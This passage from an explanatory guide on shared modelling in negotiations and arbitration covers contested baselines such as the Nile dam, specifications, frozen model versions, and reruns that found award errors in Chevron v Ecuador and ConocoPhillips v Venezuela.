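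UNECE acknowledged a "demonstrated bias" towards overestimating costs, because the analysis left out technological progress and measures such as changes in behaviour. The French-German Institute for Environmental Research had built its own database and cost model for VOCs in France and Germany, which allowed for companies replacing equipment at the end of its life. The institute found that one large cut in VOC emissions cost a tenth as much if companies had until 2010 instead of 2000. Its work tested the costs better than ASAM could, although it covered only one group of pollutants.

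### Corrections after the countries saw the result

IIASA later extended RAINS to greenhouse gases and renamed it GAINS. In 2012 IIASA invited national experts to review the input data for new European Union limits on air pollution, and 14 member states responded. The European Commission published its proposal for the limits in December 2013. The governments asked for a closer look at the model before taking formal positions. In 2014, experts from 27 of the 28 member states discussed the data with IIASA, mostly in person.

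Many countries apparently checked the inputs closely only once they could see what the results would cost them. Parties to a joint study should expect to do the same. An early review is still useful, but they will probably need a second one after the first results.

The governments agreed that nobody would negotiate in these meetings. The experts were there to clear up misunderstandings, correct obvious mistakes and identify where they expected different futures (Amann, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues, 2014, *Summary of the Bilateral Consultations with National Experts*). IIASA drafted the minutes, and the national experts corrected and approved them.

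They found several mistakes in the database. The sulphur content of road fuel was wrong for some countries, the VOC emission factor for old two-stroke mopeds was too high, and the emission factor for road wear from cars was too low. Austria thought IIASA's figure for sulphur from burning wood and other biomass was too high, while other countries thought it was too low. IIASA agreed to correct it using Austria's data.

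The most common complaint was that the model's emissions for 2005 did not match the countries' own figures. In most cases they had matched reasonably well in 2012, but the countries had since revised their figures. More than a quarter of the national totals for 2005 had changed by over 5 percent. Portugal's figure for sulphur dioxide rose from 89,300 to 176,500 tonnes, and the Czech Republic's figure for fine particles fell from 40,700 to 16,200 tonnes. The experts attributed such changes to new methods, new measurements and better data on equipment.

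Changes like these can matter a lot in a negotiation. Under a hypothetical target of halving its emissions from the 2005 level, Portugal could emit 44,650 tonnes using the old figure and 88,250 using the new one. The log should therefore record a date and version even for data about the past.

Forecasts were harder to settle. Austria doubted that new diesel cars would become as clean as IIASA assumed, or arrive as soon. The minutes give IIASA's projection of nitrogen oxides from Austrian road traffic in 2030 (12,100 tonnes), Austria's best estimate (13,800) and a range from about 9,000 to 19,000. This is a good format for disputed entries in an assumptions log because readers can see both values and how far apart they are.

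Few countries did as well with their general objections. Many expected different energy use or larger herds than the Commission did, but few said they had a complete alternative forecast ready, and IIASA had not received one by the time it reported. Modellers can't test an objection that comes without numbers. The experts also said very little about the costs of controlling emissions, although UNECE had warned fifteen years earlier of bias in the cost estimates.

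Governments still use the model. In April 2025, the convention's Task Force on Integrated Assessment Modelling judged an updated GAINS fit to support most topics in a planned revision of the Gothenburg Protocol, according to the task force's *Chairs report* (2025). The revision was still under way in May 2026.

### When the parties contest the baseline

The European governments could agree on a baseline partly because they accepted current laws and plans as a starting point. Dale Whittington, an economist at the University of North Carolina, looked at what happens when parties don't in *Contested baselines and transboundary water resources management* (2022), and distinguished three ways a baseline can cause trouble.

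People may leave the baseline unexamined and compare the world before a project with the world after it. Suppose floods kill 100 people a year before a dam is built and 60 a year afterwards. If the population near the river is growing and 120 people a year would have died without the dam, it saves 60 lives a year, not the 40 that the before-and-after comparison suggests.

A baseline may also be uncertain. One analyst may expect more flood deaths because towns are growing, while another expects fewer because warning systems are improving. They can test both forecasts in sensitivity runs, as they would for any other input.

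A *contested* baseline is harder to deal with, because the parties disagree about whether present conditions are a fair starting point. Suppose an upstream country builds a dam that leaves 48 units of water a year for the country downstream. The downstream country has received 52 units a year recently, so it calculates a loss of 4. The upstream country says that it could lawfully have used more water all along, and that only 47 units would then have crossed the border, so it calculates that the downstream country gains 1.

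Both countries accept the figure of 48 but disagree about who was entitled to the water before the dam, so better measurements of the river would not help them.

The choice of baseline can also change what the water is worth. Whittington describes Native American tribes in the southwestern United States who believe that other farmers and cities have taken their water. People often want about three times as much money to give something up as they would pay to get it. Suppose farmers would pay 10 for a unit of water but want 30 to give one up, and a tribe takes back 4 units. The farmers lose 120 if the water was theirs in the baseline, and 40 if it was not.

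The parties could run both baselines as named alternatives, and report a loss of 4 against recent deliveries and a gain of 1 against lawful upstream use. Or the modellers could report only the 48 units and let each party subtract its own baseline. Either way, the parties could state, as the European negotiators did with G5/2, that using a figure doesn't bind anyone to it. A country that thinks a baseline is illegitimate may still refuse to allow it in a joint report, since an opponent could quote the report later.

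### The Nile dam studies

Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt failed to agree on a baseline for studies of the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The dam is on the Blue Nile near Ethiopia's border with Sudan, and its reservoir can hold 74 billion cubic metres. Ethiopia announced the project in March 2011 and began building immediately, without the independent studies that international lenders would have required.

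In November 2011, Ethiopia agreed to a panel of ten experts, two from each country and four from elsewhere. The panel reported in May 2013. According to the construction magazine ENR, it found Ethiopia's study of the river's flow "very basic" for a project of this size. It warned that if Ethiopia filled the reservoir in dry years, the reservoir behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam would stay at its minimum operating level for at least four years in a row.

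The panel's report left many questions open, so in 2014 the three countries set up a committee to hire consultants and supervise them jointly. In April 2015 the committee chose the French firm BRLi for 70 percent of the work and the Dutch institute Deltares for the rest. International Rivers' *Citing Lack of Independence, Experts Pull Out of Ethiopia's GERD* reports this split and adds that the committee wanted the studies done within 5 to 12 months.

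Deltares withdrew on 9 September 2015 after three months of talks with BRLi, saying that the conditions set by the committee and BRLi did not guarantee "an independent high-quality study". It did not specify the conditions in the statement that ENR quoted, so its complaint is hard to judge. According to Whittington, Deltares had long worked with Egypt on the Nile, and by 2018 it had analysed the dam's effects for Egypt.

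On 29 December 2015, the committee replaced Deltares with a second French firm, Artelia. The countries now had two consultants and a joint committee to instruct them, but had not agreed on the baseline for measuring the dam's effects.

Egypt wanted to measure the dam's effects against current water use. A 1959 agreement between Egypt and Sudan had divided the river's average flow of 84 billion cubic metres a year, giving 55.5 billion to Egypt and 18.5 billion to Sudan and allowing 10 billion for evaporation from the Aswan reservoir. Egypt considered its existing use a plain fact and wanted the consultants to count any release below 55.5 billion as a shortfall.

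Ethiopia had never signed the 1959 agreement. If Egypt released 50 billion cubic metres in a drought, Egypt would call it a deficit of 5.5 billion, while Ethiopia would say Egypt still had most of the river. Ethiopia also feared that accepting current use as the baseline would legitimise the agreement and stop Ethiopia from using more water upstream of the dam in future.

Sudan, which was not yet using its full share, also disagreed with Egypt and wanted the baseline to be the 1959 allocations. Suppose Sudan used 14.5 of its 18.5 billion cubic metres. The other 4 billion would count as a new demand on the river if the study started from current use, but as water that already belonged to Sudan if it started from the allocations.

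The talks broke down in Cairo in November 2017. ENR's *Tripartite Talks on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam Collapse* reported that the water ministers could not agree on how to proceed with the French firms' "findings and recommendations". Whittington writes that the consultants never started the impact assessment, because they had no agreed baseline. Both accounts could be right if the "findings" came from preliminary work on how to do the study. The firms never finished the study.

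Ethiopia and Egypt blamed each other. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2020), Ethiopia said that Egypt's insistence on "historic rights and current use" as a baseline had curtailed the committee's work. In *Aide Memoire*, Egypt's foreign minister, Sameh Shoukry (2020), accused Ethiopia of obstructing every round of talks. Whittington's account supports the view that the baseline stopped the studies, but he had himself co-written a 2008 report that recommended building storage on the Blue Nile, and Egyptian policy makers had disagreed with it.

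The same disagreement returned when the countries discussed how Ethiopia should fill and run the dam. In 2019, Egypt proposed that Ethiopia release at least 40 billion cubic metres a year, except in droughts, and keep the Aswan reservoir above a minimum level while filling the dam. It defined the river's "natural flow" from historical records, which would in effect have ruled out new Ethiopian water use upstream. Egypt considered the plan balanced, but Ethiopia rejected it.

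The committee might have done better to write several baselines into the terms of reference before it hired the consultants. They could then have reported Egypt's shortfall against current use, against the 1959 allocations and against a future in which Ethiopia irrigates more land. The last baseline would have required numbers from Ethiopia, which, as far as Whittington knows, never proposed a baseline of its own. Ethiopia also had little reason to hurry, since it went on building while the committee argued.

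Ethiopia inaugurated the dam in September 2025, and the three countries still have no binding agreement on how to operate it. In June 2026, Egypt's water minister said Cairo had officially suspended the negotiations (Egypt Independent, *Egypt reaffirms position on returning to GERD negotiations*, 2026). In August, the United States offered to resume mediation and provide technical support (allAfrica, *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists*, 2026).

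On 2 November, Egypt and Sudan again invoked their historical water agreements in a joint statement, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026). Later that month, Egypt's foreign ministry responded to Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's statement that Ethiopia was ready to negotiate. The ministry's spokesman asked what new talks would achieve after some 13 years of discussion, the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported.

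## Fixing the model and the rules for using it

Two modellers can agree on every figure in the assumptions log and still get different answers. Suppose the orchard must also pay a levy of 20 percent, and both sides have marked the rate "agreed". One modeller subtracts the cost from sales and then takes the levy, which leaves (5,000 − 3,000) × 0.8 = 1,600. The other takes the levy from sales and then subtracts the cost, which leaves 5,000 × 0.8 − 3,000 = 1,000. The village will lease its land at 1,500, so the orchard passes only in the first calculation.

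### Same data, different answers

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to send a player off with a red card if he has dark skin rather than light skin. The records covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of four European countries and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams analysed the data, commented on each other's methods and then analysed the data again.

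The teams reported their answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The median was 1.31, but the answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not.

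The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave each other's work did not readily explain the spread. The teams made many different choices, including 21 combinations of control variables, which are the other factors an analyst allows for, such as a player's position. Someone who wants to know whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards can ignore position, but someone looking for referee bias should compare players in the same position. The question could be read either way, so some teams were probably answering different questions.

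Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested whether tighter instructions bring answers closer together. In their study, 146 teams each estimated how much DACA, an American programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, changed those immigrants' chance of working full-time. The teams did the task three times under increasingly strict rules.

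| Round | What the organisers fixed | Middle half of the estimates (percentage points) | Median estimate | Middle half of the sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the data source | 1.4 to 5.1 | 3.0 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| 2 | Also the groups to compare and the design | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.2 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data file | 3.1 to 5.8 | 5.0 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

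The written design in the second round did not bring the estimates closer together, which Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute largely to teams not following it fully. The instructions should have led every team to the same sample, but the samples matched only when the organisers gave the teams the finished file. The estimates were then closer too, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant and a few teams still reported extreme results. Some of these extremes may be reporting mistakes, because the organisers relied on what the teams told them and did not check their code.

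Parties to a joint study should therefore share the prepared data file as well as the rules for preparing it, and should check the file carefully. The median estimate rose from 3.2 to 5.0 points when all the teams began using the organisers' file, and any mistake in that file would have affected every team's estimate.

Researchers have since repeated such experiments with AI systems, which are much cheaper than teams of economists. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in an American stock fund. For the hypothesis about how trading volume had changed, the middle half of the agents' estimates covered 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95 percent of the variance came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half covered at most 0.25 points.

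For example, if a share's price doubles and people trade 40 percent fewer shares, trading volume falls by 40 percent in shares but rises by 20 percent in dollars. A specification could remove the disagreement by stating whether volume is measured in shares or dollars.

For the hypothesis about market efficiency, however, no single choice explained more than 17 percent of the variance. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each AI analyst received the dataset, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but the analysts still chose different control variables, statistical methods and ways of combining data from different years.

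Gao and Xiao also had AI reviewers criticise the agents' reports, but this barely changed the spread. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mainly because they imitated those reports. Human modellers may do the same, so agreement reached after reading each other's drafts is weaker evidence than agreement reached independently.

### What to write in the specification

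The specification should let a competent stranger get the same result without asking questions. For the orchard, it could contain these entries.

| Item | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Net value = (output × price − cost) × (1 − levy rate) | A modeller leaves out the levy and gets 2,000 |
| Order of operations | Subtract the cost before taking the levy | The result is 1,000 instead of 1,600 |
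| Units | Tonnes of 1,000 kilograms; price per tonne at the farm gate | Somebody enters American short tons as tonnes and overstates sales by about 10 percent |
| Signs | Enter the cost as a positive number | Entering −3,000 adds the cost to sales, and the result is 6,400 |
| Software | Name and version of the spreadsheet program | The same file gives different results on two computers |
| Permitted settings | Price from 40 to 60; all other inputs fixed | A party changes the output and the other side does not notice |
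| Outputs | Net value in a year, and the gain over grazing | One side quotes 1,600 and the other 1,100 for the same run |
| Rounding | Round only the final result | Rounding a price of 48.72 to 49 raises the result from 1,498 to 1,520, which is enough to pass |

Larger models need a few more entries in the specification. If a model uses random numbers, for example to simulate the weather, the specification should include the *seed*, the starting number that makes the program produce the same random sequence each time. Software that searches for the cheapest plan usually stops once it is close enough to the best one, so the specification should also include the permitted gap. For a plan like the European air pollution scenario, which would have cost 8.5 billion euros a year, a 1 percent gap could amount to 85 million euros a year, and two honest modellers could report different plans as the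 cheapest.

The specification also needs a *test case*, a set of inputs for which the parties already know the answer. For example, they can work out by hand that 100 tonnes, a price of 50, a cost of 3,000 and a levy of 20 percent give 1,600. Anyone who receives the model enters these numbers first. If the result isn't 1,600, they have the wrong version or have set it up wrongly.

One test case is not enough, because many faulty models would pass it. If somebody had typed 100 into the spreadsheet's formula in place of the output, it would still give 1,600 here but would be wrong for every other harvest. A second case with 80 tonnes and a price of 55 should give (4,400 − 3,000) × 0.8 = 1,120, but the faulty spreadsheet would give 2,000.

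Extreme cases are especially useful for testing the equation. If the harvest fails completely, the company loses its 3,000 and owes no levy, so the answer should be −3,000. But the equation in the table gives −3,000 × 0.8 = −2,400, as if the tax office would refund part of the loss. The parties had agreed on the equation and it worked for every ordinary year, but they should correct it so that the levy is zero when the orchard makes a loss.

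Somebody has to work out the test's expected answers without using the model. If the parties run the model and record its output as the expected answers, the test will later show whether the model has changed, but not whether it was right to begin with.

### Frozen versions and the change record

Once the model passes its tests, the parties freeze it. Each party receives a copy of the model, the data file, the specification and the test cases, and a neutral person keeps another. They can also record a *checksum*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone alters one character in the file, the code will almost certainly change, so the parties can confirm in a few seconds that they all have the same version.

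The data and the model should have separate version numbers, since new data may arrive while the equations stay the same. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Report on Party-Appointed Expert Witnesses in International Arbitration* (2026) similarly recommends that opposing experts agree on a catalogued data set, which they may update in numbered versions, and rely on nothing outside it. An expert who receives a relevant new document must promptly share it with the other. The institute warns that if documents arrive late or a few at a time, the experts' work may not match and their fees will rise.

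The parties can still change a frozen model if they record the decision. Suppose the village's adviser notices that the model still omits the 400 a year for transport. Version 1.1 adds it, and the net value falls from 1,600 to 1,280, which turns a pass into a fail. The change record works like the assumptions log but also includes the version number and the name of whoever proposed the change. The modellers should also repeat the test cases, since correcting one part of a model can break another.

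If the company refuses to accept version 1.1, the modellers can keep version 1.0 and report both, as IIASA did with Slovakia's revised figures.

The parties also need a rule about private runs. A company that is allowed to run the model only in the village's presence cannot test a compromise without revealing it, as delegations at the Law of the Sea conference found. But private runs make it easy to pick a favourable result. Five disputed choices with two options each give 32 results, and a party could run all of them and publish the one that suits it best. A reasonable rule would allow private runs but require a party to disclose the model version and every setting behind any result it relies on. The parties can also agree in advance on a few scenarios that the report will always include.

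### When experts agree on the method

Experts should discuss all this before the main calculation. The Academy of Experts advises this for expensive computer modelling, and suggests that experts on construction delays also agree on the project schedule from which they will measure the delay. English judges can order such a discussion. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a 2016 High Court case in which the defendants repeatedly ignored questions about the tests their expert planned to run. The judge ordered the parties to meet with their experts and try to agree on the scope and method of the work, and made the defendants pay the costs of the application.

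In Ciarb's survey of 419 arbitrators, lawyers and expert witnesses, between 81 and 90 percent of each professional group thought tribunals should require an early meeting on data and methods. The respondents were volunteers giving their opinions, so the survey shows the idea is popular but not that it improves decisions.

Ciarb also offers wording for procedural orders. Experts who agree on a method record it in a joint statement, including any samples and ranges they will use. If they can't agree, they must promptly tell the tribunal whether the difference could substantially change their opinions or add substantially to their fees. The tribunal may then choose a method before anyone pays for two full analyses. Ciarb adds that stating a preference this early may make the tribunal appear biased.

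### One model with switches, or two models

When the parties can't agree on a method, they can build one model with a *switch* for each disputed choice, or keep two models and run both on the same inputs. If the company assumes a price of 60 and applies the levy to sales minus costs, while the village assumes 50 and applies it to total sales, a single model with two switches gives four results, one for each combination of price and levy method.

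| | Price of 60 | Price of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy after costs | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Levy from sales | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The company's answer is 2,400 and the village's is 1,000. The price accounts for 800 of the 1,400 difference and the levy for 600. At a threshold of 1,500, the orchard fails only if the village is right about both the price and the levy. The council could not have learned this from two separate reports that gave only 2,400 and 1,000.

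A switched model also helps when the decision-maker accepts some of each side's arguments, because someone can set the switches to match. With separate models, the tribunal may need a combination that neither expert has run. Jones (2025), in *How Tribunals Deal with Damages in International Arbitration*, proposes an agreement that lets a tribunal send the experts written instructions after the hearing. The experts would only do the calculations, and the parties would see the exchange after receiving the decision.

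Two models reveal mistakes better than one model with a switch, for the same reason that an independent rebuild reveals them better than a rerun. A second model also lets the parties question the first one's structure. For example, it could treat the orchard as a 20-year investment where the first model looks at a single year, a difference that can't be expressed as two values for a switch.

To compare the two models properly, each expert has to run the other's inputs. Jones, an arbitrator, makes this the last of six steps in a procedure he developed for managing opposing experts. The experts begin with a common list of questions and a common set of evidence, and write a joint report before their individual ones. Each then calculates what the result would be if the tribunal preferred the other's assumptions and methods. Jones says the procedure has been particularly useful in complex cases,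 but he doesn't compare them with cases that didn't use it.

More than two models can be hard to manage. The issue came up in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ruling (Experts)* (2026) in *Spottiswoode v Nexans*, a British case about a cartel of power cable manufacturers that operated between 1999 and 2009. Clare Spottiswoode is claiming damages for households that, she argues, paid higher electricity bills as a result. Each of the three groups of defendants wanted its own economist to estimate the overcharge, the amount by which the cartel had raised prices.

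With Spottiswoode's economist, this would have given the tribunal four methods and up to six pairs to compare. The tribunal ordered the defendants to share one expert on the overcharge and on the value of the sales it affected. One defendant, NKT, is liable for a shorter period than the others and argued that it needed a separate analysis. The tribunal accepted that it might, but thought the shared expert could cover this in a separate chapter. The defendants can still suggest methods to the expert.

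The tribunal did not make Spottiswoode share an expert with the companies she is suing. It expected to benefit from seeing two competing methods and acknowledged that this kind of statistical work could produce several "right" answers. The ruling therefore supports limiting the number of models, but not limiting it to one.

If the parties disagree about a few known choices, one model with switches is usually the better place to start, because it is cheaper and shows how much each choice changes the results. If a lot of money is at stake, or the parties disagree about how the system works, they should pay for a second model as well.

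### Electricity planning

Electricity regulators in the United States face these choices regularly. In many states, a utility must file an *integrated resource plan*, which sets out how it expects to meet demand over the next 15 years or more. The utility enters forecasts of demand, fuel prices and construction costs into planning software, which searches for the cheapest mix of power stations, batteries and other resources that can reliably meet demand.

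Under a 2016 state law, Michigan's regulator, the Public Service Commission, consults interested parties every five years and sets scenarios and assumptions in advance, which utilities must include in their plans. The commission can then compare results between companies. Utilities may also add their own scenarios, so they can still argue for different assumptions.

In Minnesota, the utility Xcel Energy included a large new gas power station at its Sherco site in its plan for 2020 to 2034. Environmental groups obtained the company's modelling files and hired consultants to run them in the same software, EnCompass. The consultants removed the gas station, changed some other assumptions, and found that wind, solar power and batteries could replace it at lower cost. In June 2021 Xcel dropped the station and proposed smaller gas turbines and a new transmission line instead. The state regulator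 approved a revised plan in February 2022.

The groups' runs may have helped change Xcel's mind, but the station had also met public opposition and renewable energy had been getting cheaper. The case does show that outsiders challenging a model in this way need a licence for the software and consultants who know how to run it, since the files would have been of little use to the groups without them.

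### When the right answer is not in the model

The strongest argument against freezing a model is that the model may leave out the best answer. Planning software can choose only from the resources the modellers listed. If they leave out batteries, it will never recommend batteries, however expensive gas becomes. The orchard model likewise compares only fruit trees with grazing, so no setting can show whether the village would do better to graze sheep between the trees. A party that has signed the specification may then find it hard to object, because the result follows correctly from a model it agreed to.

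Before the modellers freeze the model, they can ask each party to name the outcome it believes is right, then check whether any permitted setting would produce it. If the village names sheep among the trees, the modellers will see that they need another option. Under Michigan's rule, a party that dislikes the fixed scenarios can also present its own alongside them.

AI agents may make it cheaper to look for missing alternatives. After their experiment, Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the defensible ways to analyse a published study's data and another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result. They applied it to ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars each. In one study, every valid analysis gave an effect in the same direction as the published finding, while in another only 22 percent did. The published papers mostly did not discuss the choices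 that could overturn their conclusions.

Parties could use such a list when they write their specification, although the agents may overlook things too. In the earlier experiment, the agents tried a narrower range of methods than human researchers did. The parties would also have to decide for themselves which alternatives are reasonable, because an agent could reject a method as invalid and so remove the option that one side cares about.

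A party that wants to delay the decision could keep proposing new options. To prevent this, the parties can set a deadline for proposals before the first results. After that, anyone with a new option would have to run it at their own expense, and the report would include it in an annex with the settings they used.

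## Rerunning the model and finding errors late

Once the modellers publish a result, anyone with a copy of the frozen model can check it. Suppose the orchard study reports a net value of 1,440, and the village's adviser wants to know whether the agreed inputs produce that figure.

### How to rerun a model

The adviser needs the frozen version of the model, its specification and the assumptions log. She uses the checksum and the test cases to confirm that she has the right files, then types the inputs from the log into a clean copy. If she only recalculated the modellers' finished file, she would get 1,440 again even if the file contained a mistyped number. That would confirm that the published figure came from the file, but not that the file matches what the parties agreed.

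Her own run gives 1,240. The gap of 200 doesn't tell her who is wrong, so she compares the two calculations line by line.

| Line | Report | Adviser's rerun | Effect on net value | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 51 | 50 | 80 | The log says "average of last year's monthly prices" but not whether to weight the months by sales |
| Cost | 3,000 | 3,050 | 40 | The adviser used a contract that the company had since replaced |
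| Transport | 300 | 400 | 80 | The modeller mistyped the agreed figure |

The transport figure is an *original error* and the cost is a *rerunner's error*, so neither 1,440 nor 1,240 is right. The price is an *unstated choice*, since both averages fit the log. After the adviser and the modeller correct their mistakes, the net value is 1,360 with one average and 1,280 with the other. The parties can choose an average or report both results.

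The adviser should compare the individual lines even if the totals match. If the modeller had typed 49 instead of the agreed price of 50 and also typed 300 for transport, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and the report would have given the correct value of 1,280. In a model with more multiplication, the size of one mistake's effect can depend on whether another has been fixed, so the adviser should correct the mistakes one at a time and record the order.

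### Chevron v Ecuador

In 2011, a court in Lago Agrio, Ecuador, ordered the oil company Chevron to pay about $19 billion, which a higher court later cut to about $9 billion. An international tribunal found in 2018 that representatives of the plaintiffs had written the judgment in corrupt collusion with the judge, and that Ecuador had breached an investment treaty with the United States. The tribunal then had to decide how much of Chevron's legal costs Ecuador should repay. Chevron claimed $793.9 million in 13 categories.

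The tribunal ordered Chevron and Ecuador to build a joint damages model with switches for the disputed items. They could not agree on one, so each filed its own, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fourth Partial Award on Track III* (2025). The tribunal entered its decisions into both models, but neither could handle all of them. Chevron's model left out ten of the law firms and other suppliers whose bills were in dispute. Ecuador's model subtracted fixed sums before applying percentage cuts, but in one category the tribunal wanted to cut the costs by 85 percent and then deduct $150,000 that Chevron had already recovered. Subtracting the $150,000 first would have lowered the result by only $22,500.

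The tribunal worked around such problems and took its final figure from Ecuador's model, which needed fewer workarounds. It also reduced the total by 15 percent, partly because of poor billing records and partly to allow for errors in its own calculations. On 17 November 2025, it awarded Chevron $180,402,691.43 before interest.

Ecuador asked for a correction 30 days later. Ecuador and its experts had entered the tribunal's written decisions into Ecuador's model and got $175,750,372.31. They could not say where the tribunal had gone wrong, but they sent the tribunal a step-by-step explanation and the completed spreadsheet. Chevron replied that the gap between the two results "almost certainly" came from the workarounds.

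The tribunal compared Ecuador's entries with its own and found five differences, which it set out in its *Decision on the Respondent's Request for Correction and Interpretation* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026).

| What the tribunal had decided | What went wrong | Whose error |
|---|---|---|
| Add 30 days to every cut-off date, because law firms send their invoices after doing the work | The end dates for nine American court proceedings lacked the 30 days | Tribunal |
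| Exclude all spending on media and public relations, government relations, and activities unrelated to Chevron's defence | The tribunal never entered these exclusions in the model | Tribunal |
| Deduct $27,395 that Chevron had recovered in related lawsuits | Ecuador deducted it twice | Ecuador |
| Exclude one firm's fees from an American racketeering lawsuit | Ecuador left them in | Ecuador |
| Halve the fees of one expert in the Lago Agrio case | Ecuador counted them in full | Ecuador |

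For one of the American proceedings, for example, the tribunal had allowed costs for work done until 31 July 2013. It should have entered 30 August in the model to include invoices for the last month's work. Adding the 30 days should by itself have increased Chevron's compensation, so Ecuador's rerun included a correction against its own interest. The missing exclusions were worth much more. On 5 February 2026, a majority of the tribunal reduced the award by $4,682,538.98, or 2.6 percent, to $175,720,152.45. Interest up to the award fell by about another $1.05 million.

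Ecuador's total was only $30,219.86 too high because deducting the $27,395 twice had partly offset the other two mistakes. Someone who compared only the totals might have attributed the difference to rounding.

Chevron had also argued that Ecuador's method produced nonsense. One group of Chevron's lawyers in Ecuador had billed $26.2 million. Ecuador's expert had deducted 60 percent of this amount in one part of the model and 50 percent in another, which seemed to leave a fee of minus $2.6 million. The tribunal explained that the deductions had different purposes. It had excluded half of the fees because it was not sure they were reasonable. It had used the 60 percent to help estimate the baseline (here, what Chevron would have spent on its defence in a fair trial), and had subtracted that estimate from the compensation as a whole.

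Grigera Naón (2026), the third arbitrator, would have rejected Ecuador's request. He argued in *Note of Dissent* that the 15 percent reduction had already settled who bore the risk of calculation problems. His argument was reasonable, because the reduction had cost Chevron more than $30 million and was partly an allowance for mistakes like these. But such an allowance is meant for undiscovered mistakes. Once the tribunal knew it had forgotten to enter its own exclusions, keeping the old total would have meant awarding money it had decided not to award.

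### When two models agree on the wrong answer

The tribunal had used Chevron's model to check the result from Ecuador's. Chevron's model gave $180,931,578.58, which was $528,887.15 (0.3 percent) higher. The correction was nearly nine times that difference.

According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's decision, the same corrections would have changed the result from Chevron's model too. The tribunal didn't calculate by how much, because it thought the extra work would be disproportionate and would not affect the award. Both totals therefore contained the same error. The tribunal had left its decisions out of both models, much as Imperial College London had used IIASA's cost curves in its second model of European air pollution.

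Even so, the comparison was good evidence that neither model had a large arithmetic mistake. Two teams working for opposing sides had built the models, and the results were close when the tribunal gave them the same instructions. But the comparison couldn't show that the tribunal had entered everything it had decided.

A tribunal with two models could have a different person fill in each one, working only from the final text of its decisions. If one person forgot the spending on public relations, the totals would probably differ by millions of dollars and somebody would look for the reason. The two people shouldn't share a list of inputs, since anything missing from it would be missing from both models.

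They should also compare the figures that make up the totals. More than half of the original gap between the models came from the costs of court proceedings in Argentina, where the results differed by 2.8 percent.

### ConocoPhillips v Venezuela

In 2007, Venezuela nationalised ConocoPhillips's interests in three oil projects. On 8 March 2019, a tribunal awarded three of the company's subsidiaries about $8.73 billion. That August, the *Decision on Rectification* (2019) from ICSID, the World Bank Group's centre for investment disputes, reduced the award by $227,100,863, or 2.6 percent.

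The tribunal had calculated the companies' lost income after taxes. These included a windfall tax that depended on the oil price, and the tribunal worked out its rate in dollars per barrel. In 2014 the rate for the Petrozuata project was 10.80, so the tax on 36.2 million barrels was $390,960,000. For 2021 the rate was 0.15, but the tribunal treated it as 0.15 percent and got $54,300 instead of $5,430,000. It made the same mistake in other years and for the other two projects. This understated the taxes and overstated the lost income, so the companies received about $80.2 million too much.

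A careful reader could have spotted this error without running a model. Production was the same in both years and the 2014 rate was 72 times the 2021 rate, so the tax for 2014 should have been 72 times as high, but in the award it was 7,200 times as high.

The other $146.9 million came from a contract that entitled one of the companies to compensation for discriminatory measures, including this tax. Venezuela's lawyers noticed that the tribunal had calculated the compensation for the whole Petrozuata project, although the company owned only 50.1 percent of it. They proposed multiplying each year's amount by 50.1 percent.

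When the tribunal reworked the table, it found that the amounts were out of date. While drafting the award, it had changed the tax figures in one column but had not recalculated the compensation in another. The compensation for 2015, for instance, should have started from a quarter of the 2014 tax, or $390,960,000 × 0.25 = $97,740,000, but the table listed $101,203,324. The company's share of the correct amount was $48,967,740, while Venezuela had calculated $50,702,865 from the outdated amount.

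The correct compensation for all the years totaled $139,807,899, about $5.2 million more than Venezuela had proposed. Neither side could work out where the original amounts came from. Venezuela scaled them down anyway, while ConocoPhillips suggested that the tribunal could explain how it had calculated them. If someone rerunning a model can't reproduce a column of figures, it is safer to ask how they were calculated before correcting anything else in the column.

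The tribunal had also swapped two digits in the total, writing $286,740,989 instead of $268,740,989. The $18 million error no longer mattered once the tribunal replaced the whole amount.

According to Argus Media's *ConocoPhillips Venezuela expropriation award cut*, rival lawyers represented Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó, whom different governments recognised as Venezuela's leader. Both sets of lawyers submitted the same request, so the tribunal did not have to decide who spoke for the country.

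### Checking the correction

ConocoPhillips accepted Venezuela's figures for the windfall tax, including a reduction of $13,098,972 for Petrozuata. The tribunal recalculated the reduction as $15,123,640 but could not explain the difference, because Venezuela had not supplied detailed calculations for the project. Ecuador's completed spreadsheet had made that kind of comparison possible.

The tribunal's corrected table contains enough numbers to test Venezuela's figure. Income tax would have taken half of any extra profit, the company owned 50.1 percent of the project, and the tribunal discounted future income. The effect of a mistake in one year's tax is therefore:

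reduction in compensation = missing tax × 0.5 × 0.501 × discount factor

For 2021, this is 5,375,700 × 0.5 × 0.501 × 0.6204, or about $835,000. The seven affected years add up to within a few dollars of Venezuela's figure, so the tribunal's extra $2,024,668 must have come from something else, such as a change to another year or a mistake in the original addition.

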